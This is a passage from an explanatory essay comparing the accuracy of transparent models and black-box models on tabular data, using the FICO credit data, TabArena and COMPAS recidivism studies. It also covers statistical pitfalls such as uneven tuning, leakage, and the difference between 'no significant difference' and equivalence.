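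Even the corrected figure is well below 0.80. The rule set is nearly as good as a black box at sorting applicants into two groups, but much worse at ranking them, because everyone in a group gets the same prediction. The poor ranking would matter little to a lender who only approves or rejects at that one cut-off, but a lot to one who sets interest rates by risk or wants to move the cut-off. Duke's team criticized the rules for giving a yes or no when loan officers generally want a probability, and for ignoring late payments and the age of accounts, which borrowers would expect to count.

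The accuracy of the random forest baseline depended heavily on which team trained it. IBM's forest was 73.1% accurate on this dataset, whereas Duke's reached 69.7% at best. This 3.4-point difference is far larger than the gap between Duke's model and its strongest rivals. IBM's team tuned the minimum leaf size, which may partly explain the difference. Duke's report that its model significantly outperformed random forests is therefore weak evidence about forests in general.

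### The same data in a 2025 benchmark

A fairer test of the black boxes comes from people with no entry in the contest. Erickson and colleagues included HELOC in TabArena. These are the AUCs after tuning, with each method allowed to average several of its own settings:

| | AUC |
|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 (a tabular foundation model) | 0.801 |
| EBM | 0.799 |
| LightGBM (gradient boosting) | 0.799 |
| Random forest | 0.793 |
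| Logistic regression | 0.786 |

Each figure has a margin of about ±0.005. The best black box leads the EBM by 0.002, a difference no lender would notice. The EBM also scored 0.799 with its default settings, so the tie didn't depend on a long search for better ones. The random forest's deficit has shrunk to 0.006, which supports the suspicion that Duke's version was unusually weak. Plain logistic regression is about 0.015 behind the leader, a small but fairly consistent loss in performance from fitting only straight-line relationships.

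The Duke model wasn't in the benchmark, and the splits were different, so its 0.806 isn't comparable with these scores to the third decimal place. But the tie itself survived better tuning and seven more years of progress in black boxes. (TabPFNv2 is older than the current TabPFN-3.5, which might do slightly better.)

### How far the result extends

The FICO data is enough to show that transparent models sometimes predict as accurately as black boxes. At least two kinds of additive model, built by different people, matched strong black boxes on a real financial problem. It is harder to argue from this data that transparent models match black boxes on tabular data in general.

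Chen and colleagues attributed the tie to the quality of the inputs. Each of the 23 columns already has a clear meaning, so an algorithm doesn't need to construct a better representation of the data. In their experience, most machine learning methods perform almost equally well on data like this, perhaps after a little work on the inputs. The results fit that explanation. A FICO researcher who used machine learning to challenge the US FICO score, the company's main product, also concluded that a credit-scoring model can be transparent and still predict very well. FICO sells transparent scorecards, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it also has far more credit data than any entrant had.

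A sceptic can accept this explanation but object that the challenge didn't test one possible advantage of neural networks, which is finding useful patterns in a person's raw credit history, such as a run of payments that arrive a little later each month. Credit experts had already reduced each person's history of accounts and payments to 23 summaries, and every contestant had to start from those. The External Risk Estimate strengthens the objection. It appears in both of IBM's rules and has its own subscale in Duke's model, yet neither model shows how the estimate was calculated, so part of the prediction may come from a calculation that the reader can't see. Repeating the comparison without that column would show how much the small models rely on it, and repeating it on the raw payment records would test whether neural networks predict better when they have the full history.

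The tie between transparent and black-box models in this challenge is weak evidence about problems where the inputs nearly determine the outcome. Even the best models got more than a quarter of the applicants wrong, presumably because the data leave out much of what leads to default, such as a future illness or job loss. When the inputs predict the outcome this poorly, a more flexible model has little room to improve on a simple one. The screening of applicants probably lowered the achievable accuracy further by removing easy cases. The tie is still useful to a lender with the same kind of applicants and the same 23 input variables.

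## Predicting re-arrest: short rule lists and the COMPAS score

Rudin's other main example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the re-arrest score whose long questionnaire she criticised as error-prone. Courts and prisons in several US states use it to estimate whether someone will commit another crime. Staff ask a defendant 137 questions, such as whether a parent ever went to prison and how many friends take illegal drugs. Software then produces one score for any new offence and another for violent offences. As *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains, both run from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Equivant (formerly Northpointe), the company that sells COMPAS, keeps the full formula secret.

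In 2016 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published the COMPAS scores and criminal records of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, which Northpointe disputed. Researchers have since used the data to study accuracy, because it includes both a secret model's predictions and the actual outcomes. The most widely used file covers 7,214 defendants. About 46% of them faced a new criminal charge within two years of the assessment, which is the outcome to be predicted. A model that always predicts "no new charge" is therefore right about 54% of the time.

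### How CORELS searches for the best rule list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a transparent model could do the same job. The team, which included Rudin, wrote a program, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS). They described each defendant by 13 yes/no inputs, including five age bands, and combined these into about 122 candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". CORELS chooses which conditions to use and in what order. Each rule predicts the most common outcome among the training cases it catches.

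CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = (share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The team set λ to 0.005, so each extra rule adds the same penalty as misclassifying 0.5% of the training data. With 6,217 training cases, a rule has to remove at least 32 mistakes to be worth adding.

There are about 25 billion ways to arrange up to five of the 122 conditions. CORELS avoids checking them all with a method called *branch and bound*. It starts from an empty list, adds one rule at a time, and keeps a record of the best complete list so far. For each partial list, it also calculates a minimum for the R of every list that begins the same way:

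minimum R = (share of cases the rules so far misclassify) + λ × (number of rules so far)

This works because the first rule that applies gives the prediction, so later rules can't correct an earlier mistake. Suppose the best list so far has an R of 0.350, and two opening rules already misclassify 34% of the training cases. No list that begins with those two rules can have an R below 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.350, so CORELS discards all such lists at once. It can even discard a beginning with a minimum R of 0.345, because any further rule would add 0.005.

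The first few rules often catch few people and make few mistakes, so this minimum is low at the start and rules out little. CORELS has other ways to narrow the search:

- It rejects any rule that classifies less than 0.5% of the training cases correctly, since the list would do at least as well without it.
- When two partial lists contain the same rules in a different order, it keeps only the better order, because both leave the same people for later rules.
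- It counts unavoidable mistakes. If 100 people have identical inputs and 40 of them faced a new charge, every possible list gets at least 40 of the 100 wrong. CORELS adds such mistakes to the minimum for people whom no rule has caught yet.

Counting the unavoidable mistakes made the largest difference on the Broward data. Without that step, the search ran for more than two hours before hitting its memory limit. CORELS finished in about 36 seconds on a laptop when the step was included, after examining about 28 million partial lists. It typically found the best list within a second or two and spent the rest of the time proving that no better one existed. Angelino and colleagues estimate that the same search would have taken 13.5 days in 1984, the year CART was published, which helps explain why older programs relied on rules of thumb.

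When the search finishes, CORELS produces a *certificate of optimality*, which is a proof that no list built from the same conditions has a lower R on the training data, so a better search could not have found a better list of that kind. IBM's team could not prove the same of its rule sets on the FICO data. The certificate doesn't guarantee accuracy on new cases or cover other kinds of model, such as trees or additive models. It also depends on choices people made beforehand, such as the age bands and the value of λ.

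### The rule list and its accuracy

This is the list that CORELS found most often:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The rule about young men doesn't apply to a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences, but the next one does, so the list predicts a new charge. None of the three rules applies to a 24-year-old woman with the same record, so the list predicts no new charge.

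Angelino and colleagues fitted ten lists using ten-fold cross-validation, setting aside a different tenth of the data each time. Seven lists contained the rules above, though not always in the same order. The other three had an extra rule that predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences, because in those training sets it removed just enough mistakes to outweigh the penalty for adding a rule. The extra rule reverses the prediction for the 24-year-old, so her prediction depends on which tenth of the data they set aside.

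The lists correctly predicted about 66.5% of the test cases on average, and COMPAS about 66.0%, if a medium or high score counts as predicting a new charge. The difference is three or four people in a test set of 692, and each method's accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so the two were about equally accurate. The team also tested random forests, AdaBoost (an early form of boosting) and several other methods, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

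The tie with random forests and boosting was not a demanding test of parity, because the team ran those methods with default settings and gave them the same kind of yes/no inputs as the rule list. A forest could not distinguish a 27-year-old from a 44-year-old, because both fall in the band from 26 to 45. The experiment shows that a short rule list can predict about as well as a forest from these coarse inputs. A tuned black box with exact ages and counts might have done better.

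### Two inputs and 400 volunteers

When Angelino and colleagues restricted CORELS to age and prior offences, it found the same two-rule list in all ten folds. The list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS, so the task did not require all 13 inputs.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found a similar result with logistic regression. Their model with seven inputs was right 66.6% of the time, against 65.4% for COMPAS, according to the Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* A version using only age and number of previous convictions reached 67%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). Dressel and Farid also recruited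 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each participant short descriptions of 50 defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time on average.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Each description contained only a few facts, most of them strong predictors, and the volunteers learned after every answer whether they were right. Under nearly the same conditions, Lin and colleagues got similar results: 64% for volunteers, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression.

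They then tested predictions of violent re-arrest, which happened to only 11% of defendants. COMPAS and logistic regression were both 89% accurate, while volunteers reached 83% with feedback and 60% without it. But predicting that nobody would be re-arrested for a violent crime is also 89% accurate, so the volunteers' lower accuracy mainly shows that they overestimated the risk.

A test of ranking was more informative. For 1,954 people on probation elsewhere, Lin and colleagues gave volunteers information on ten further risk factors, such as employment and drug use, but no feedback. The half that volunteers ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance. An established checklist, the LSI-R, captured 74% in its riskiest half, and logistic regression captured 80%. The extra information improved the logistic regression's ranking but hardly helped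 the volunteers. (Researchers from the earlier study contested these results, Scientific American reported.)

The experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that two inputs were enough in Broward County partly because the public file contains little else. With richer records, a model that uses more inputs can rank people better, and in this experiment that model was still a logistic regression. They compared human predictions with those of formulas and did not fit a black box, so the experiment doesn't measure the accuracy gap between transparent and black-box models.

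### Tuned black boxes in Florida and Kentucky

An earlier study, *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015), compared transparent models with stronger competitors. It used SLIM, a program that searches for small whole-number weights, to fit scoring systems. On many re-arrest problems, these systems were as accurate as boosted trees and other powerful methods. But CART and a newer tree-building program, C5.0, could not produce models that were both accurate and readable. CART was also the only transparent method in Breiman's comparison with forests.

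The most thorough comparison is by Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, another team that included Rudin. They used records of 1,954 people from Broward County and 250,778 from Kentucky, and predicted six kinds of new charge over six months and over two years. They tuned most of the methods by cross-validation. These are the AUCs for any new charge within two years:

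| | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Logistic regression | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| EBM | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Single tree (CART) | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Scoring system (RiskSLIM) | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | |
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.605 | 0.711 |

Courts in several states use the Public Safety Assessment, a published scoring system. Wang and colleagues count logistic regression with many inputs as a black box, but a reader can still follow each of its terms.

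In Broward County, the EBM was slightly ahead of both XGBoost and the random forest. However, its AUC varied by almost 0.03 between folds, so a sample this size can't reliably show a gap of 0.01. The Kentucky data has 128 times as many people, and the scores varied by only about 0.004. XGBoost came first on all 12 Kentucky problems, with the best transparent model between 0.004 and 0.015 behind. Wang and colleagues describe this as performing approximately as well, which is reasonable if a gap of 0.015 counts as a tie. But XGBoost's lead was consistent, and a similar lead in Broward County could easily have gone undetected because the dataset was smaller.

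Neither model in the Kentucky study was tuned much. The team tried six settings for XGBoost and only one for the EBM, because the EBM was slow to train on so much data. A fuller search could have widened or closed the gap.

The smallest models lost more accuracy. In Kentucky, RiskSLIM, a successor to SLIM that produces probabilities, gave each person one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three, and another for at least five. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to risks of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. A judge could work this out mentally, but the model's AUC was 0.051 below XGBoost's. The EBM closed most of that gap with a much longer model.

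Not every study of re-arrest finds that transparent models are as accurate as black-box models. Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, compared models on parole data from Georgia and found trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and interpretability, with no model best on all three.

### Why a tie with COMPAS is weak evidence

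The COMPAS formula is secret, but it may not be complex. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a weighted sum of five variables, without giving the weights. After Dressel and Farid published their results, Equivant stated that its risk scores use six inputs, not 137, and that the other questions assess a person's needs, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to reconstruct part of the formula in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* and concluded that it depends nonlinearly on age. A sum of six inputs with a curve for age would be an ordinary additive model, which anyone could read if Equivant published it. The finding that CORELS and COMPAS are equally accurate may therefore be a comparison of two small models.

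COMPAS was also at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues note that its developers appear to have built it for people on parole, whereas Broward County used it for defendants awaiting trial. CORELS was trained on cases from the county itself, with the same outcome definition as the test cases, and it minimised the same kind of yes/no mistakes that the researchers counted.

Wang and colleagues tested models trained in Kentucky on people in Broward County, and vice versa, to measure how much local training matters. An EBM trained in Kentucky had an AUC of 0.612 for two-year general re-arrest in Broward County, compared with 0.663 for one trained locally. For XGBoost, the AUC fell from 0.659 with local training to 0.617. Both losses are larger than any gap they found between the best black-box and transparent models. COMPAS, at 0.631, did better in Broward County than all nine models from Kentucky,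 the best of which reached 0.619. That comparison is rough, since the models had different inputs and the Kentucky ones were trained to predict charges that led to conviction. A version of COMPAS fitted to Broward County might have beaten the rule list.

The tie in accuracy still matters to the county, which could apparently replace a secret commercial score with three printed rules and get about as many yes/no predictions right. The Kentucky results are much better evidence for the wider claim that transparent models match black boxes on tabular data, because there the transparent models were compared with tuned black boxes trained on data from the same people.

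### Errors in the data, and arrests as a stand-in for crime

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year rule unevenly. It left out people without a new charge if their records covered less than two years, but kept people with a new charge even if COMPAS had assessed them too recently for a full two years of records. ProPublica's file therefore contains too many repeat offenders, and the 46% rate is too high. This affects every model's test cases, but it doesn't affect every model equally, because CORELS and the random forests were also fitted to the inflated rate and COMPAS was not.

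*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) models the time until re-arrest, so defendants followed for only a short time still contribute data for that period. Of its 8,690 defendants, 2,410 (28%) had a re-arrest on record, although the follow-up periods differ from those in the two-year file. The paper aims to study racial disparities after accounting for COMPAS scores, not to compare types of model.

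*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses a logistic regression with three inputs (age, prior offences and the COMPAS score) and leaves uncertain cases unclassified, so a court would still have to decide those. In nearly all test runs, the method kept both kinds of error to about 20% among the people it did classify.

Even with better record-keeping, nobody would observe the outcome of real interest, which is whether a person commits another crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that reliable data exist on who gets arrested, but not on who commits crimes. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) stresses how hard it is to find a valid substitute for actual offending, and asks whether re-arrest models do more than flag young defendants. The Broward data record no reoffending for someone who commits a burglary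 without being caught, and they count someone charged by mistake as a repeat offender. In Kentucky, Wang and colleagues reduced the problem of mistaken charges by counting only charges that led to a conviction, but this did not reduce the problem of undetected crimes.

If such errors were random, they would lower every model's score and tend to shrink the gaps between models. But police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, so some of the errors follow patterns, and a flexible model may be better at fitting those patterns too. XGBoost's lead of about 0.01 in Kentucky is in predicting convictions, and it may not be any better at predicting crime.

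## How a comparison of accuracy can mislead

IBM's random forest was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than Duke's on the FICO data, although both teams used the same algorithm on the same dataset. A model's measured accuracy depends on the work that went into it as well as on its type, and mistakes in that work can bias a comparison towards either transparent or black-box models.

### Faults in the set-up

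Uneven tuning favours whichever model is tuned more. In the CORELS experiment, the forests and boosted trees ran on default settings, which helped the rule list. One remedy is to try the same number of combinations of settings for each model. Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities and tried 25 combinations for every type of model that had settings to tune. This still isn't perfectly fair, because 25 combinations cover the options of a single tree much more thoroughly than those of a boosted ensemble.

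Some researchers copy their rivals' scores from earlier papers, so the models aren't tested in the same way. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) did this in *XNNTAB*, which presents a neural network for tabular data that ends in a weighted sum of learned features. They scored it by five-fold cross-validation and compared it with published scores from a single split, averaged over 15 random restarts. On a dataset of hand gestures, XNNTab's accuracy was 0.665 and the best copied score was 0.655, with a reported standard deviation of up to 0.144. Given that spread, the lead of 0.010 isn't evidence that XNNTab is more accurate. Copying can favour either side, depending on whose split was easier, and readers can't tell which. The scores the team produced itself are more informative. On the largest dataset, XGBoost led by 0.064 in F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms,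 though the paper describes XNNTab as "slightly below XGBoost".

A single split of the data into training and test sets can also favour either model by chance. If researchers try several splits and publish only one, the published split tends to favour the model they hoped would win.

Tiny datasets usually make transparent and black-box models look equally accurate. With 300 test cases, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 80% is about 4.5 points either way, which is wide enough to hide most differences, and flexible models often need more data to outperform simpler ones. Old benchmark datasets have a similar bias if someone reduced the problem to a few well-chosen columns. Choosing datasets by hand can favour either kind of model. Billa and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons for relying on a few familiar datasets, and Erickson and colleagues kept only 51 of the 1,053 datasets they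 considered for TabArena.

*Leakage* occurs when the inputs contain information that nobody would have at the time of the prediction. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Just Not That Simple*, predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year. Two of their inputs, absences and past failures, included data from the final year itself. Such leakage can shrink the gap in accuracy between models, because logistic regression can use a column that reveals much of the answer about as well as XGBoost can. The team considered it harmless because it made the task easier for every model. Leakage favours black boxes when near-copies of the same case appear in both the training and the test data, because a flexible model can memorise them.

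Transparent models are also more likely to match black-box models in accuracy when experts have prepared the inputs, as with the External Risk Estimate in the FICO data. A neural network can prepare the inputs instead, as in XNNTab. Its final sum is easy to read, but a neural network computes the features in that sum, and the rules that describe those features are incomplete. On census data, the rule for one feature covers only 24% of the people who strongly activate it.

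Finally, many comparisons come from people with a method to promote, which Billa and colleagues warn can bias results unintentionally. This bias can favor either kind of model: Rudin's team tested its own transparent models, and Prior Labs tested its own black box. The potential for bias is less obvious in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, in which Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 model runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data. One of the team, Mathias Kraus, had also developed IGANN, an additive model in the comparison. The extensive tuning makes a weak baseline less likely, but a replication by outsiders would still be useful.

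### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Suppose two models face the same 2,000 test cases, and on 10% of them one model is right and the other wrong. The remaining 1,800 cases say nothing about which model is better. If the black box wins 110 of the 200 disputed cases and the transparent model wins 90, the black box is ahead by 20 cases, or one percentage point. The standard error of that difference is approximately

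√(share of disputed cases / number of test cases) = √(0.10 / 2,000) ≈ 0.7 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 points. McNemar's test, which checks whether the disputed cases could have split this unevenly by chance, gives a p-value of about 0.18, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true gap were one point, a test of this size would miss it about 70% of the time. Finding it 80% of the time would take roughly 7,800 cases. So a reader who takes a report of "no significant difference" to mean that the models are equally accurate could be wrong.

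This mistake favours a finding of parity, and its effect grows as the test gets smaller. Very large tests can mislead in the other direction. With a million cases, the standard error falls to 0.03 points, so a gap of 0.1 points is statistically significant even if it is too small to matter.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 2,000 cases were five records each from 400 patients, the real uncertainty would probably be larger. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) shows how to allow for this by treating each patient's records as a group.

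Retraining a neural network from a different random start gives a slightly different model, which adds noise that a bigger test set can't remove. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, re-examined a comparison of two training methods, each run twice, whose AUCs were within 0.006 of each other. They calculate that two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of showing that the methods were within 0.01 of each other. An 80% chance would take twelve runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

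### Equivalence margins

To show that two models are about equally accurate, researchers need an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference they would treat as negligible. In an equivalence test, they assume that the gap is at least that large and check whether the data rule this out. In the standard version, the models count as equivalent at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

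Suppose the 200 disputed cases had split 102 to 98. The observed gap would be 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from about −1.0 to 1.4. That would show that the models are equivalent within a margin of two points, but not within one. Researchers can also report the smallest margin that the data support, here about 1.4 points, so that readers can compare it with the margin they would accept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in another setting.

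A lender who wants a transparent model wouldn't mind if it were more accurate, so a one-sided *non-inferiority* test, which checks only whether the model is worse by more than the margin, fits the question better. Hong and colleagues give better interpretability as a reason to use such a test. With the 110–90 split and a margin of two points, the transparent model fails, because the data can't rule out a loss of 2.2 points. The same data show neither a significant difference nor that any loss is within the margin, so the test was too small. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) puts this result in a separate category, "no difference detected", and never treats it as equivalence.

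Researchers have to fix the margin in advance, because anyone who has already seen the gap can choose a margin that gives the conclusion they want. One percentage point of accuracy is a common convention, but *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), which uses it, acknowledges that there are no uniquely correct limits. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement rather than a round number. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, one point means 1,000 more wrong decisions. If 5% of applicants default and all the extra mistakes are missed defaulters, the lender misses another fifth of all defaults.

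The people who build the models are not well qualified to judge whether that is acceptable, because the lender knows what a bad loan costs and applicants know how a wrongful refusal harms them. If the burden-of-proof rule became law, a regulator would have to weigh both, and the margin it chose would largely determine how many black-box models the rule banned.

### How the measure decides the verdict

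Besides the students, Bell and colleagues predicted which houses in King County, Washington, were worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide where to send inspectors. They assumed that assessors could inspect a quarter of the houses. These are the results for the leading black box and two transparent models:

| | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
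| AUC | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Precision in the top 25% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Recall in the top 25% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Precision is the share of houses on the list that are expensive, and recall is the share of all expensive houses that are on the list. XGBoost leads the best transparent model by 0.01 in accuracy and 0.07 in precision, but trails it by 0.01 in AUC. Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes do better on measures that reflect limited resources.

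The precision gap is doubtful, though. About a quarter of the houses were expensive, so precision and recall would be equal if every list contained a quarter of all houses. The two are nearly equal for logistic regression but not for XGBoost, whose list was probably shorter. XGBoost's lead in recall is only 0.03. The AUCs are also suspect, because XGBoost's accuracy and F1 imply that its yes/no answers alone would have an AUC of 0.84. That is exactly the published figure, so the team probably didn't use the model's full ranking.

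Measuring accuracy at a single cut-off tends to make transparent and black-box models look equally accurate, because it ignores how well a model ranks the cases on each side of the cut-off, which was the weakness of IBM's rule set. AUC measures ranking but ignores calibration, which can bias the comparison against either kind of model, since both can be badly calibrated.

Relative scores can also make a gap look small. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose predictive power means improvement over a constant guess. If the constant guess is wrong 40% of the time and the best black box is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model with 90% of the black box's improvement is wrong 13% of the time, so it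 makes 30% more mistakes than the black box.

Rankings can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose a black box beats an additive model by 0.001 in AUC on 40 of 50 datasets and loses by 0.02 on the other ten. It wins 80% of the datasets, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. Yet the additive model's average AUC is 0.003 higher, and only its wins are large enough to matter. An average can mislead too, if one or two unusual datasets supply most of the gap. It is more informative to count how often each model wins by a margin large enough to matter, and how often neither does.

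### What gets counted as transparent

A broad definition of transparency makes a finding of equal accuracy more likely, because it lets larger and more flexible models count as transparent. Billa and colleagues count a method as interpretable if a person can work through the whole model, understand its parts separately, or at least follow the general procedure. They also say there is no consistent way to compare interpretability across different kinds of model.

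A decision tree with 400 leaves is a borderline case of a transparent model. A reader can follow one applicant's path through perhaps ten questions, but can't keep the other 399 leaves in mind or easily see how debt generally affects the predictions. An additive model with 30 inputs is long but readable if it includes ten pair terms. If it includes all 435 possible pairs, the heat map for each pair is still clear, but debt appears in 29 of them, so its overall effect is very hard to see.

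Billa and colleagues count nearest neighbours as transparent because of its procedure, which is to predict from the most similar past cases. Anyone can understand this idea and inspect the ten cases behind a prediction. But the model is the entire table of past cases, and "similar" has no plain meaning when it combines 30 columns. Counting it as transparent would also make it harder to distinguish transparent models from tabular foundation models, which Shaheen and colleagues believe work much like nearest neighbours.

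Averaging several readable models sometimes produces another readable model. Averaging the log-odds of ten additive models merges the ten curves for each input into one, so the result is still an additive model. Averaging ten different trees doesn't produce a small tree. If an average of trees counted as transparent merely because each tree is readable, a random forest, which is usually treated as a black box, would count as transparent too.

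Obster and colleagues ranked all models on one scale of interpretability, first by type and then by number of parameters. Among models usually considered interpretable, those ranked as more interpretable predicted less accurately, but there was no such relationship among black boxes. The scale ranks even an unwieldy model of one type as more interpretable than the smallest model of the next type, so the correlation depends partly on a debatable ordering.

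Even short models can be harder to use than they look. In a survey for *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), people judged how a change in an input would affect a prediction. They were much worse at judging the size of the effect with logistic regression than with a linear version of the model, and only one respondent found logistic regression easier. In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz notes that it isn't clear what interpretability is, and tries to clarify it by examining why linear models and decision trees are highly interpretable and how additive models keep some of that quality. Benchmark organisers can't settle what should count as transparent, but they can publish the size of every model they count as transparent.

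### Studies that asked people

Bell and colleagues surveyed 168 people who worked in schools about the student models and 168 who worked in real estate about the housing models. Each person saw one transparent model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one random forest. Some of the forests came with SHAP, a method that shows how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction. For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house and named the input they thought affected its predictions most overall.

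Performance on these tasks did not differ significantly between transparent models and forests, and people found the transparent models more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree chose the input at the top as the most important, even when the instructions indicated otherwise. The paper concludes that black boxes may be as explainable as interpretable models.

That conclusion treats "no significant difference" as no difference. On the first task, the published test statistics imply that 33 of the 160 people analysed in each survey succeeded with only one kind of model, 20 with one kind and 13 with the other. Those numbers are consistent with a difference of ten percentage points. The forests were also less opaque than usual, because participants saw each input shaded by its overall importance, which revealed the answer to the second task. Neither task required people to find a mistake in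 a model, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a transparent one.

Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, asked 201 medical students to rate visual explanations of individual predictions from 1 to 7. One group saw models that detect heart disease from 13 inputs, and the other saw models that detect tumours in brain scans. The table gives each model's accuracy and median rating:

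| | Heart: accuracy | Heart: rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

(A support vector machine separates the classes with a boundary, which in this study could be curved.) The ratings fell into three groups, with trees and forests at the top and the neural network at the bottom, rather than declining steadily as accuracy rose. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, an earlier study by the same team (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021), also found a much less gradual trade-off than the usual charts suggest.

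These accuracies are weak evidence about whether transparent models match black-box models. The heart data cover only 303 patients, and the neural network's 10.5-point lead over the tree was not statistically significant. The paper calls the advantage of deep learning on such simple data almost negligible, but ten points would matter a great deal to patients. On the scans, the black box's lead is exaggerated because linear regression, run on its default settings, did worse than always answering "no tumour", which would be right 55% of the time.

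The ratings have a similar problem, because they measured first impressions rather than understanding. Herm and colleagues suggest that the forest scored almost as well as the tree because participants did not see all of its 100 trees. In a second experiment, 98 people rated the brain-scan network with various explanations attached. Highlighting the areas behind a prediction raised the network's median rating from 2 to 6, although it did not make the network's calculation any easier to follow.

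### Designing a fair comparison

A lender that wants to know how much predictive performance it would lose by using a transparent model should first write down the measure, the margin and a limit on the transparent model's size, such as 20 curves and five pair terms. The measure should match the decision, so a lender that sets interest rates by risk should use log loss or expected profit rather than accuracy at one cut-off.

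Two teams, each wanting its own kind of model to win, could then work from the same raw records with the same computing budget and number of hours. Each team may construct new inputs and records how long that takes. The teams swap their finished inputs and refit their models, which separates the effect of the model from the effect of the preparation. Someone outside both teams holds the test data, preferably applications from a later period, and checks that no input contains information from after the decision. The teams fit any model that depends on a random start several times.

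The test must also include enough applicants. Suppose the lender compares accuracy with a margin of one percentage point, and only one of the two models is right on 10% of cases. The lender then needs about 6,200 applicants for an 80% chance of showing that an equally accurate transparent model is not worse by more than the margin. With fewer, the lender should expect an inconclusive result.

*General Pitfalls* recommends starting with simple models, then trying additive models and more complex ones, and measuring performance at each step. The lender could publish results for the whole series, from a three-rule list to the best black box, with an uncertainty interval for each difference in accuracy. Readers could then find the accuracy gap that applies to them, whether they accept only models that fit on an index card or would also accept an EBM with 20 heat maps.

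## Why simple models often tie: noise and the many good models

On the FICO and Broward County data, where transparent and black-box models tied, no model predicted the outcome well. Defenders of parity don't think this is a coincidence, and some mathematics supports their view.

### The best achievable accuracy

Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants with identical records default. The most accurate prediction a model can make from those records alone is that everyone in the group will repay, which is wrong 30% of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all applicants is the *irreducible error*, and the best achievable accuracy is 100% minus that figure. Both depend on the outcome being predicted and on which inputs are available.

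Another way to describe this group is that its usual outcome is repayment, and chance flips the outcome to default 30% of the time. Now suppose chance flips a share r of all outcomes, whatever the inputs. A model that predicts the usual outcome with accuracy a will be right about the actual one if it was right and no flip occurred, or if it was wrong and a flip occurred:

accuracy after flips = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = r + (1 − 2r)a

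The r at the front is the same for every model, so it cancels when we subtract one model's accuracy from another's:

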